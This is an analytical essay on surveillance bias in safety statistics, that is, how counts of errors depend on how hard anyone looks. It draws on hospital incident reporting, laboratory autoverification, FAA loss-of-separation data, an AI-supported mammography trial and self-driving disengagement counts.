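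Hospitals might also scan more because their patients develop more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risk, but critics questioned whether billing data were good enough to do so. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the test in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, using detailed clinical data from 208 hospitals. The share of patients with a recorded clot within 30 days of surgery rose from 1.13% in the hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in those that scanned most. No other hospital characteristic they examined was significantly associated with the clot rate. The gap remained but was smaller than in the billing data, 1.7-fold instead of 2.7-fold, so the earlier figures may have exaggerated the bias.

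Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014) found in *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging* that hospitals scanned more if they were teaching hospitals or had more trainee doctors per bed. The malpractice climate and the local market were also linked to how much hospitals scanned. A hospital's legal climate should have little effect on whether its patients develop clots, so it is less likely that hospitals scan more because their patients have more clots.

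Studies in which doctors scanned more routinely also report more clots. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of patients with serious head injuries, reports clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors scanned only when they suspected a clot, 15.1% where they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and 20.7% where they scanned everyone twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, so the exact values are uncertain.

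Counts of more serious clots may depend less on how often doctors look for them. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compares 16 studies of intensive care patients. Where doctors performed more CT scans, they found more lung clots overall, but scanning had no significant relationship with the number of clots outside the smallest branches of the lung's arteries. Sixteen studies may be too few to detect a modest relationship. Still, a large clot is more likely to cause symptoms that prompt a scan, whatever the hospital's scanning policy.

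A hospital that removes a check can appear safer for the same reason that the hospitals with few scans did. Before automating anything, managers can test how much a count depends on looking. They could plot the near misses their pharmacists recorded each week against the hours the pharmacists spent reviewing orders. If near misses rose and fell with hours while the number and type of orders stayed about the same, much of the count depends on how long the pharmacists spend looking. The comparison works best when the hours vary for reasons unrelated to risk, such as staff illness, because managers may otherwise have assigned more pharmacists to the weeks or wards where they expected trouble.

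### Reporting rates in English hospitals

If a low incident count indicated a safe hospital, or a high count a careful one, counts should be related to patient outcomes. Howell, Burns and colleagues tested this in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), using data from England's national reporting system, which received 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2013. Regulators were using the reporting rates to judge hospitals. Howell and colleagues expected safer hospitals to report more, because staff who take safety seriously would both report incidents and prevent them.

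For 2011, they found no significant association between a hospital trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. The reporting rate also had no significant association with patients' ratings of their care, the number of beds or teaching status.

Reporting rates did correlate with what staff said about reporting. They were higher where staff said that the trust encouraged reports (0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on changes (0.20), and lower where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). They were also higher where more staff said they had reported an incident in the past month, but were not significantly related to whether staff had seen one. These correlations fit the view that the rate reflects willingness to report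 more than the number of incidents, but they are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts.

Howell and colleagues found no link with mortality, so a regulator cannot use reporting rates as a stand-in for it, but the rates may still contain information about safety. Most hospital deaths have nothing to do with errors, and they cite research that found only a weak association between this mortality measure and the share of deaths that were avoidable. That noise could hide a real relationship between reporting and safety.

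Some associations did appear among incidents that harmed patients. Trusts with more clinicians per bed (a figure that excludes nurses) reported less harm, perhaps because care there was safer or because clinicians file fewer reports than other staff. The paper's abstract links more reporting to fewer legal claims, but its tables show no significant relationship between claims and overall reporting, and they show more reported harm where there were more claims.

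Reports from pharmacies had about three times the odds of describing an incident without harm, perhaps because more near misses happen there or because pharmacists scrutinise prescriptions closely. Either way, software that took over pharmacists' checks could remove a disproportionate share of the near misses from the national count. Only 16% of the reports recorded what kind of staff member had filed them, so an analyst who saw the count fall would struggle to tell whether pharmacists would have filed the missing reports.

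### What happened when software took over

The most direct evidence would come from hospitals that replaced a human check and measured both what the check caught and what got past it, before and after the change. No published study appears to have done this for medication orders or laboratory results.

If software took over the checking of medication orders and logged nothing, thousands of errors could disappear from the count. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* describes a standardised effort to record what pharmacists corrected while verifying inpatient orders. In six weeks they intervened on 7,187 errors, of which 175 could have been life-threatening.

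Few US hospitals have been able to measure the effect of removing this review altogether. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* explains that inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order before a patient receives the drug. Vanderbilt's partial automation produced a count of alerts but no audit of the orders its rules released.

Laboratories have gone further, because a technician's review of test results is easier to turn into rules. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes software that took over part of this review for four blood-clotting tests at a large hospital in Shenyang, China. The software checks whether the analyser is working properly, whether each result falls within set limits, how far it differs from the patient's previous result, and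 whether the four results make sense together. It releases results that pass and holds the others for a person to review.

Before relying on the software, the laboratory ran it alongside two human reviewers. In May 2017, the software passed 10,828 of 13,949 samples, including 5 that the reviewers would have stopped. Small clots had probably distorted the results of those 5. Wang and colleagues added a rule to catch such cases, and in June the software passed 11,257 samples, none of which the reviewers would have stopped.

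In July the laboratory began to release passing results without human review. Over the next six months, Wang and colleagues reported the share of samples that passed (about 79% of 83,699) and how long results took, which fell from 126 minutes to 101. They did not report how many of the released results were wrong. They conclude that the software can "guarantee medical safety", but their evidence comes from the trial, when people were still checking everything. The June trial found no wrong releases in 11,257, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 11,257. At that upper limit, roughly 18 of the 66,000 results released over the following six months would have been wrong. That may be an acceptable rate, and perhaps a better one than technicians achieved, but the trial cannot show whether it was better because any error the reviewers missed would have been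 counted as a correct result.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a similar sequence for thyroid tests. During the trial, two senior technologists re-examined a random 151 of the 4,540 results that the software had passed, and found no errors. Checking passed results is the right way to measure how often the software releases wrong ones, but with a sample this small, the error rate could still be as high as 2%. In the first three months of routine use, the software passed 43,224 results, but the technologists' sample from that period consisted of 381 results it had held back. That sample could show whether the software was stopping too many results, but not whether it was releasing wrong ones.

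Another laboratory noticed a fault because staff were still reviewing results by hand during the software's trial. According to *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, small disturbances such as unstable voltage slightly altered some electrolyte results. The changes were too small to trigger the software's comparison with earlier results, so it kept approving the results. After noticing the problem, the laboratory tightened its limits. If the same fault had first appeared a month after the manual review ended, the laboratory's count of problems would probably have stayed at zero until a doctor questioned a result.

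Professional guidance also focuses on the period before launch. The *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, written for Croatian laboratories, require a comparison of automatic and manual validation before routine use. This is sensible, but the comparison measures the catch rate only once, with that month's instruments, patients and rules. A laboratory could keep measuring it by sending a small random share of passed results to a technician who does not know that the software has passed them. If the Shenyang laboratory had done this with one in thirty of its 66,000 released results, it would have reviewed about 2,200.

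The editorial *When Silence Signals Safety* raises a related concern about AI that screens prescriptions and suppresses alerts it rates as low-risk. Staff may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that the order is correct. The editorial argues this but does not measure it. If it is right, doctors and nurses who handle the order later would also check it less carefully, and they would record fewer near misses and incidents.

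### The case for keeping the reports

People who run reporting systems can reasonably answer most of this by saying that the systems exist to help hospitals learn. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at the 34 hospitals that had captured a harm in its 2008 sample. All relied on staff reports for much of their safety work. Their main reason was that people involved in an event can describe the patient, the circumstances and the likely causes in more detail than other methods provide.

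Making this defence means giving up the claim that the count measures safety. Of the 34 administrators, 22 said that underreporting makes measurements of harm inaccurate, and 10 said that the data are sometimes hard to interpret. Howell and colleagues similarly suspect that the real value of the English reports is in the written descriptions, and suggest that hospitals concentrate on why incidents happen instead of how often.

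How much hospitals learn from reports is also uncertain. They investigated 28 of the 40 harms that staff had reported in the 2008 sample and changed their policies after 5. For the 2018 sample, Fierce Healthcare reports that the inspectors had enough information on 48 captured harms, of which hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. A hospital therefore cannot point to the volume of its reports as proof that it is learning. These low numbers do not prove that the systems fail, however, because one good investigation can prevent many later harms, and a hospital can learn from falls without investigating every one.

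The organisations that accredit US hospitals told HHS OIG that when they inspect a hospital, they focus on how it uses its information about harm, and that they would not specifically examine how it collects that information unless they saw signs of a problem. A hospital that received far fewer reports after automating a check could therefore pass an inspection if it handled the remaining reports well.

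In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies work with other organisations to align definitions of harm, so that hospitals capture more of it. If hospitals adopt broader definitions, their counts should rise even if care stays the same. If a hospital introduces the new definitions and automated checking in the same year, its total could hold steady because the extra reports from the broader definitions hide the loss of reports that its reviewers used to file.

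## Telling more errors from better detection: air traffic and flight crews

The FAA, the US aviation agency, had to sort out a similar mix of changes in 2010, when recorded air traffic errors jumped while it was changing how controllers reported them. In one part of the system, computers had been detecting errors the same way for years, which gave the auditors who investigated the jump an advantage that hospitals usually lack.

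Controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, usually 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically near an airport, and 5 nautical miles or 1,000 to 2,000 feet at cruising altitude. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft break both the horizontal and vertical limits at once. In 2010 the FAA called such a loss an operational error if the controller had caused it. Most operational errors breach a safety margin without bringing the aircraft close to a collision.

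### A rise of 53% in one year

Recorded operational errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010 (the US fiscal year begins in October). The FAA attributed most of the rise to better reporting. *Aviation Safety* (2011), by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists changes that give this explanation some support. In July 2008 the FAA began introducing a confidential programme that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. A year later it stopped recording controllers' names in its central database of errors. In July 2010 it stopped setting each facility a maximum number of errors, a target that had encouraged supervisors to leave out minor ones. It was also bringing in software to detect losses of separation around airports, where it had relied on staff reports.

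The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, tested the FAA's explanation in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) by looking at en-route centres, which guide aircraft at high altitude. A computer at each centre registers any violation of the minimum distance, and GAO notes that this technology had not changed significantly in recent years. It was therefore a fixed detector, meaning a way of finding errors that stayed the same while the rest of the system changed. If controllers had only become more willing to report, the en-route count should have barely changed, but it rose by 39%.

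| Facilities | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,234 | 1,887 | +53% |
| En-route centres | 353 | 489 | +39% |
| All others (mainly towers and approach control) | 881 | 1,398 | +59% |
| All others, without 147 reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | +42% |

The last row excludes the effect of a change in definition. Approach controllers in Southern California had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. In 2010 the FAA's safety overseers revoked the waiver and reclassified 147 landings as errors. Controllers had presumably handled many similar landings in earlier years that weren't counted as errors.

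Without those landings, the error count at facilities that depended on people to report errors rose by 42%, only slightly more than at the centres with automatic detection. If errors really increased by 39% everywhere, the count at the facilities without automatic detection would have gone from 881 to about 1,220, and better detection would explain only 31 of the 653 additional errors. About 73% of the rise would be real, and 23% would come from the reclassified landings.

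The DOT Office of Inspector General claimed only that part of the rise was real. That caution was sensible, because chance alone makes the calculation imprecise. Counts of 353 and 489 are compatible with an underlying rise of anywhere from about 21% to 59%. If the underlying rise was 21%, better detection would account for around 185 of the additional errors instead of 31.

### How fixed was the detector?

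The computer raised the alerts, but staff at the centre investigated each one and classified it as an operational error, a pilot deviation (a loss of separation caused by the pilot) or a non-event, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009). Some alerts are properly non-events, for instance when pilots flying by sight have taken responsibility for keeping their distance. FAA officials told GAO that en-route centres had begun asking for fewer errors to be reclassified, because staff trusted that nobody would be punished. The recording rate may therefore have changed even though the catch rate was fixed.

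The auditors' earlier work gives some idea of how many errors staff could have hidden by misclassifying them. For the 2009 report they examined 97 pilot deviations from six en-route centres and 143 alerts and other reviews from five. None should have been classified as an operational error, and one should have been a "proximity event", a loss of separation so slight that the FAA did not count it. Across en-route and approach facilities there were only 484 pilot deviations with a loss of separation in fiscal 2007, and the auditors estimated that between 1 and 7 were really controllers' errors. Centres therefore cannot have been hiding 136 errors a year (the size of the en-route rise) among the pilot deviations. They could have hidden some among the non-events, because the auditors chose which alerts to examine by judgement instead of at random. But if staff had been hiding so many that more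 honest classification could raise the count by 39%, the 143 reviews should probably have turned up more than one slight loss.

Other changes are harder to rule out. The 2013 audit mentions better tools for replaying radar and voice recordings, which made it easier to establish that an error had occurred. It also mentions a new emphasis on pilots repeating instructions back correctly, which led staff to report an error when a controller missed an inadequate readback. They had previously treated such cases less strictly. Either change could have raised the en-route count even if the computer and the controllers' performance stayed the same.

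The choice of years matters too. Recorded errors had been between 1,338 and 1,391 in each of the three years before 2009, so the 53% rise is measured from an unusually low base. GAO compared the second quarter of fiscal 2008 with the same quarter of 2011 and found that the error rate had risen by only 13% en route but by 97% around airports. If real errors had risen by 13% in both places, the share of errors recorded around airports would have had to grow by about 74%. The three-year comparison therefore suggests that most of the rise around airports came from better reporting, while the one-year comparison suggests that hardly any did. I would give the annual figures more weight, because a single quarter contains only around a hundred en-route errors and chance could easily shrink a rise of 30% to 13%. But the two results differ too much to support a precise split.

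Rapid hiring was also a plausible cause of more errors. Rinaldi, then president of the controllers' union, told a Senate subcommittee that reporting explained most of the increase (Rinaldi (2011), in *Air Traffic Control Safety Oversight*). But he conceded that hiring 7,800 controllers in five years had strained the system, since experienced controllers had to supervise trainees, who made up 22% of the workforce. That strain could explain a real rise in errors, but it explains a sudden rise less well, because the hiring had been going on for years while the count stayed flat.

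FAA officials suggested to GAO that the confidential programme might have caused some errors by making a few controllers less careful once they no longer faced punishment, but they had no measurement of this effect. If they were right, a reform meant to improve the count also added to the errors being counted.

The en-route comparison is good evidence that reporting did not explain the whole rise. It is weaker evidence of how much of the rise was real, and weaker still for towers and approach control, where the work is different and errors may not rise at the same rate as en-route errors. A hospital can use the same test if one unit keeps the old way of finding errors when the others change. That unit should closely resemble the others, and its staff should classify errors by the same rules throughout.

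### Did the serious errors rise as well?

Better detection should mostly add minor errors, because people were already likely to notice the serious ones. The FAA graded errors A, B or C by how much of the required distance the aircraft had lost, with A the worst. Category C errors rose from 618 to 1,059. Rinaldi attributed this largely to the new software around airports, which measures to a hundredth of a mile and detects losses that no controller could see on a screen.

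The software probably cannot account for most of the increase. According to GAO, facilities used it for about two hours a month, or one day a year. The FAA expected that reviewing all the software's output would produce 600 to 900 additional reports a day. One day's reports would explain the 441 additional category C errors only if every facility had been running the software, which was not the case, and reviewers had confirmed at least half of the reports.

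The combined rate of the more serious errors, Categories A and B, also rose, from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations (36%). There were 37 Category A errors in fiscal 2009, 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The first of these increases could easily be due to chance and the second is not conclusive, but the rise in the combined rate is hard to attribute to software that measures hundredths of a mile. That rise supports the view that controllers were making more errors.

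Runways show the opposite pattern. GAO reports that runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, rose from 11.4 per million tower operations in fiscal 2004 to 17.8 in 2010, but the most serious incursions fell from 53 in 2001 to 6 in 2010. The FAA widened its definition of an incursion in 2007. It also installed ground radar that warns controllers of possible collisions, and reported incursions increased at many airports after the radar came into use. The radar may have been exposing minor incursions and helping controllers prevent serious ones, but a manager looking only at the total would have concluded that runways were becoming more dangerous.

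### Errors that never reached the official count

Staff can also keep errors out of the count after someone has noticed them. At the approach control facility for Dallas/Fort Worth, managers deliberately misclassified 62 controller errors, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. An FAA audit in March 2007, a few months before investigators arrived, had called the facility's review process "commendable". The facility's count was low partly because managers misclassified errors, which an auditor could not detect by checking whether they had a proper procedure.

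The DOT Office of Inspector General then looked for the same practice at 13 other facilities and found 3 misclassified events among 372, so Dallas/Fort Worth appears to have been an exception. The same report's results on radar reviews are more worrying. Facilities around airports had to review two hours of their own radar recordings each month. They found no operational errors in the six months before FAA headquarters began selecting facilities for unannounced audits, and ten in the three months afterwards. The actual number of errors is unlikely to have changed that much, so a count of zero deserves little trust when the people reporting it know when their work will be checked.

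Many other errors were reported only to the confidential programme. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) found that about half of the events controllers reported there were "unknown", meaning they were not in the FAA's official database. GAO put the share at 65% for 2010, but it excluded a category of events that probably did not need reporting. With the same exclusion, the inspector general's figures for fiscal 2011 give 62%, so the two audits roughly agree. FAA officials told GAO that the unknown events were likely to be minor. Many were, but between July 2008 and June 2011 the official database lacked 74 of the 253 events that reviewers had rated potentially hazardous.

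Reports to the confidential programme did not feed into the official count, which undermines part of the FAA's explanation for the rise in 2010. The programme could raise the count only indirectly, by making controllers more willing to tell their supervisors as well. It could also lower the count. Filing a confidential report satisfied most of a controller's duty to report, so some controllers may have stopped telling supervisors about errors they would once have disclosed.

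The committees that review the confidential reports do not verify the unknown ones, because asking the facility about an event would reveal that a controller had made a mistake, and controllers might then stop reporting. Without verification, the reports cannot be used as a reliable count. The auditors still recommended adding the confidential losses of separation to the official total. The FAA objected that its software already captured the vast majority of losses. The auditors replied that they knew of no attempt to compare the two sets of records, which could have helped to estimate how many losses both had missed.

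### The jump to 4,394

On 30 January 2012 the FAA introduced new reporting rules and put the software around airports into full use. Its *Air Traffic Organization 2012 Safety Report* (2012) gives 4,394 confirmed losses of separation for the fiscal year. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* compares this with 1,895 the year before, which would be a rise of 132%.

The 1,895 included only operational errors, which by definition were caused by controllers, whereas the 4,394 also included losses of separation caused by pilots. The 1,895 also depended on an FAA ruling. In August 2011, controllers in Charlotte cleared 157 take-offs and landings while part of a disabled airliner stuck out into the protected area beside the runway. The FAA first recorded these as runway incursions, then decided that safety had not been compromised and that they were non-events. If it had kept them, the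 total for 2011 would have been about 2,050, and errors would have appeared to rise by 9% that year instead of staying level.

The FAA had predicted a rise and did not present the count of 4,394 as a sign of growing danger. An official told WTVR (2013) that the agency was now identifying things it "never did before". The FAA intended to set a new baseline from a full year of data in 2014. Setting a new baseline is the right way to treat a break in a series, but it does not show whether 2012 was safer than 2011. Analysts could have linked the two series if the FAA had run the old method alongside the new one for a year.

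Better detection can distort a ratio as well as a count. In 2011 the FAA adopted the System Risk Event Rate, which is the number of high-risk losses of separation per 1,000 losses of every kind. Its target was 20 or fewer, and the result for fiscal 2011 was 24.5. In 2012, reviewers rated 41 of the 4,394 losses as high-risk, or 9.3 per 1,000. Some of that improvement may be real, but finding more minor losses lowers the rate even if the number of dangerous events stays the same. FAA officials had acknowledged to GAO that the target came from a period of human reporting and might not suit electronic data. If a hospital reported serious drug errors as a share of all drug errors, software that logged every trivial error would lower that share in the same way.

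Automatic detection also left a lot of work for staff. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had 16 people to investigate losses of separation, a job that more than 300 had previously done at least part-time. Reviewing all the software's output would have added about 40 to 55 reports a day to each person's workload. They instead investigated only losses in which the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. The official count therefore still depended on how much effort the FAA could spare, even with automatic detection.

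### NASA's voluntary reports and its pilot survey

The reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA is much larger, receiving 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Pilots have a personal incentive to file, because the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and meet certain other conditions. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much pilots fear FAA penalties. It also depends on traffic. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air traffic, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

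NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate the reports. According to the FAA, even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. Like hospital reports, ASRS reports are better suited to explaining why something happened. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* argues that there is "no substitute" for knowing why a person erred, and says such reports complement statistical and monitoring systems. For example, one report of a confusing taxiway at Los Angeles led the airport to enlarge a painted marking and move it.

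To get rates, NASA surveyed pilots. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that fatal accidents are too rare to give timely warning of a change in risk. Voluntary reports come only from people who choose to write them. Surveying a sample of pilots could in principle avoid both problems, because the researchers decide whom to ask and can ask how much each pilot has flown. Contractors interviewed 29,000 pilots between 2001 and the end of 2004, according to SpaceNews. NASA hoped the survey would become permanent, but handed it to a pilots' union in 2005, and the project was curtailed in January 2007 (GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009)).

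Reviewers disagreed about how bad the survey was. GAO considered the design appropriate but thought that sampling and other issues complicated the analysis. The National Research Council was more critical, finding that the sample contained too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few of small ones, and that the team had not investigated how much bias came from pilots it could not find or who did not respond. The council advised against using the data to measure rates or trends (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). An analyst can correct for the excess of wide-body pilots by giving their answers less weight, but correcting for the missing pilots is much harder without knowing how they differ from the others.

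These were faults of execution, and a better-run survey might have worked. It would still have had a more basic limit, because pilots cannot report errors they never noticed. A hospital that surveyed its nurses after automating the pharmacists' review would have the same problem.

### Do airlines with more incidents have more deaths?

If incident counts measured danger, airlines with more incidents should have a higher risk of killing their passengers. Barnett (1997) compared the two for major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. The correlations were all negative:

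| Events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Airlines with more recorded events had, if anything, slightly better safety records. Barnett also points out that leaving out minor events strengthened this pattern, though one might expect it to do the opposite.

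This correlation does not show that accidents protect passengers. There were only about ten major US airlines at the time, and with ten data points a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Deaths are also extremely rare. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) estimates that someone who took a random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. An airline's death risk over six years therefore depends mostly on whether it happened to have a single deadly crash.

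Surveillance bias does not explain the pattern well either. Careful airlines may report more minor incidents, which would push the first correlation down. But serious accidents are hard to conceal, so the bias should fade towards the bottom of the table, and instead it appears to grow. The safest reading is that these correlations are mostly noise and do not support ranking airlines by incidents. Yorio and Moore did find that minor events predicted deaths in mines, but they had data on more than 27,000 mines.

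Trends can mislead in the same way. Barnett notes that accidents and incidents per 100,000 US domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds. A regulator relying on the combined rate would have thought that flying had become twice as dangerous when it had become much safer.

### Removing the second pilot

The changes described so far mostly added ways of finding errors, mainly those made by controllers. Proposals to fly airliners with fewer pilots would remove one. In one version, a single pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that such flights could not be shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included the loss of cross-checks, in which each pilot verifies what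 the other has done, as well as drowsiness and the chance that the lone pilot might fall ill.

Even two-pilot crews miss many of their own errors. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records the crew's errors, whether or not the crew notices them. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that crews failed to detect or respond to about 45% of the errors in a large collection of these audits. That figure includes errors the crew noticed but let pass, so the share they missed is smaller. Crews may also be more careful when someone is watching them. Even so, a count based on pilots' own reports must leave out many errors, most of them probably harmless.

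A second pilot can also report errors, so removing one could reduce reports even if the number of errors stayed the same. This is an inference, not a finding of the European study. If both pilots notice an error and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 36%. With one pilot it is 20%, so the number of reported errors would fall by 44%. In practice, two pilots often discuss what happened and decide together whether to report it, which would make the drop smaller. But some errors are noticed only because one pilot sees the other make them, and a lone pilot would never report those.

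An airline or regulator comparing the two kinds of flight should therefore use evidence that does not come from the cockpit crew, such as data from flight recorders or the en-route centres' computers. The computers cover the cruise, when the lone pilot would be flying, and they already detect errors that two pilots missed. In the DOT Office of Inspector General's sample of 166 pilot deviations, 53 involved pilots who repeated the correct altitude to the controller and then flew to a different one, and another 27 involved faulty equipment or a wrongly programmed navigation system.

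The computers would register such a mistake only if it brought two aircraft too close together, so they would miss a wrong altitude with no other aircraft nearby. Losses of separation are also so rare that a trial would need a very large number of flights to detect a modest difference. But the computers' alerts would not depend on how many people were in the cockpit to notice the mistake, as long as the staff who classified the alerts did not know which flights had one pilot at the controls.

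## Choosing outcomes the removed check did not produce: breast screening and driverless cars

An independent outcome is one that comes to light without the check that was removed. In a study of cockpit crews, a loss of separation that the en-route computers register is an independent outcome. A manager can test for independence by supposing that the check has missed an error and asking whether anyone would still learn of it. The near misses that pharmacists record fail this test. Deaths from overdoses pass only partly, because somebody will notice the death but may not trace it to the dose.

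Researchers have used outcomes that are fairly independent of the removed human checks to evaluate both AI that does part of the work of reading breast scans and cars that drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Sweden invites women for a breast scan every 1.5 to 2 years, or every year if their risk is higher (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Two radiologists normally read each scan, so that one can catch what the other misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group,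 software gave each scan a risk score and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Most scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

When two radiologists read each scan, a clinic can count the cancers that one missed and the other caught. Like pharmacists' near misses, these cases will probably become rarer in the records once most scans have a single reader. The number of cancers found at screening also depends on the readers. A drop could mean that fewer women have cancer or that readers are missing more cancers.

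An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. It is usually found because the woman notices a lump or another symptom, which she can do regardless of who read her scan. A fast-growing tumour that a radiologist misses therefore adds to the count of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
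|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading by two radiologists. Its protocol set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. If the true rate were 18% higher, a group of this size would have about 17 more interval cancers than with two radiologists.

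The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 that were larger than two centimetres or were otherwise at a similar stage, compared with 48 in the other group. They counted 75 invasive cancers in the AI group and 89 in the other. They present these comparisons as descriptive, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Interval cancers are an imperfect record of what the readers missed. A missed tumour that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next scan, and if a radiologist finds it then, it never counts as an interval cancer. The count also depends on the schedule. A clinic that switched from screening women every two years to every year would have fewer interval cancers even if its readers missed just as many tumours, because the next scan would come sooner. Randomisation deals with both problems in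 Sweden, since the two groups should have had similar tumours and similar schedules. A clinic comparing its own results before and after a change would have to keep the schedule fixed.

### Why sensitivity is harder to interpret

Sensitivity, here the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the radiologists working with AI did not find more cancers simply by calling back more healthy women.

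But sensitivity depends partly on how many cancers screening finds, because those cancers count in both the numerator and the denominator. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement could therefore have occurred without any reduction in interval cancers.

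If all 76 of the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have dropped by about 76, but they dropped by 11. Even the favourable end of the confidence interval for the absolute difference, as given in The ASCO Post, implies a drop of only about 37. Some of the 76 may reflect chance differences between the groups, but the gap suggests that most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years.

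Some of those cancers would probably have caused harm later, and the women may benefit from early treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up cannot show which cancers are which. Later screening rounds could offer a clue, because if AI mostly found dangerous tumours early, the women in that group should have fewer left to find.

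Sensitivity was not higher for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the type most often suspected of being harmless. This does not show that AI avoided finding more harmless cancers. In-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, and only about 7 of the interval cancers in the AI group and 4 in the other were of this type. Screening's measured sensitivity for them is therefore likely to be high whatever the readers do, and it would barely change if AI found many more.

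This is why the interval cancer rate was a good main outcome for the trial. Finding harmless cancers cannot lower it, and it would rise if the readers began missing dangerous ones.

### How far the Swedish result extends

A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is good evidence about replacing two readers with one reader and AI, including any tendency for that reader to read less carefully when the software gives a low score, but not about removing the last reader. To evaluate AI that reads images alone, hospitals need other methods, such as the audits of AI-read chest X-rays that a later section covers.

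The results also took a long time, because researchers had to wait two years after the last scan for interval cancers to appear. They published in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined the trial. A clinic that buys a newer version of the software has to assume it performs at least as well as the version tested in the trial.

Most clinics see too few interval cancers to use them as a measure without pooling results. A clinic that screens 10,000 women with the usual double reading would expect about 18, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 26. A 20% rise would add only three or four. A regional or national programme could pool its results, but a single clinic would need a quicker measure, such as a second reading of a random sample of scans.

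### Why California stopped counting disengagements

When companies first test self-driving cars on public roads, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel to supervise and take over if necessary. A disengagement is a switch out of automated driving, often because the safety driver has taken control. California long required companies to report every disengagement during testing, and people often compared companies by how many miles their cars drove between disengagements.

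The safety driver is both the check and the main source of the count. Suppose a test car makes 100 errors in a month. Its driver takes over for 80 of them, and the software recognises another 10 and hands over control, so the company reports 90 disengagements. If the company then removes the driver and the software performs as before, the count will fall to at most 10, the errors that the software recognises. The other 90 may end harmlessly or in a crash, with nobody in the car to intervene.

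The count was also unreliable while the driver was still there. A cautious driver who took over at the first sign of trouble would make the car look worse than a driver who waited, which is another form of the surveillance bias that affects hospitals. A company could also lower its count by telling its drivers to wait.

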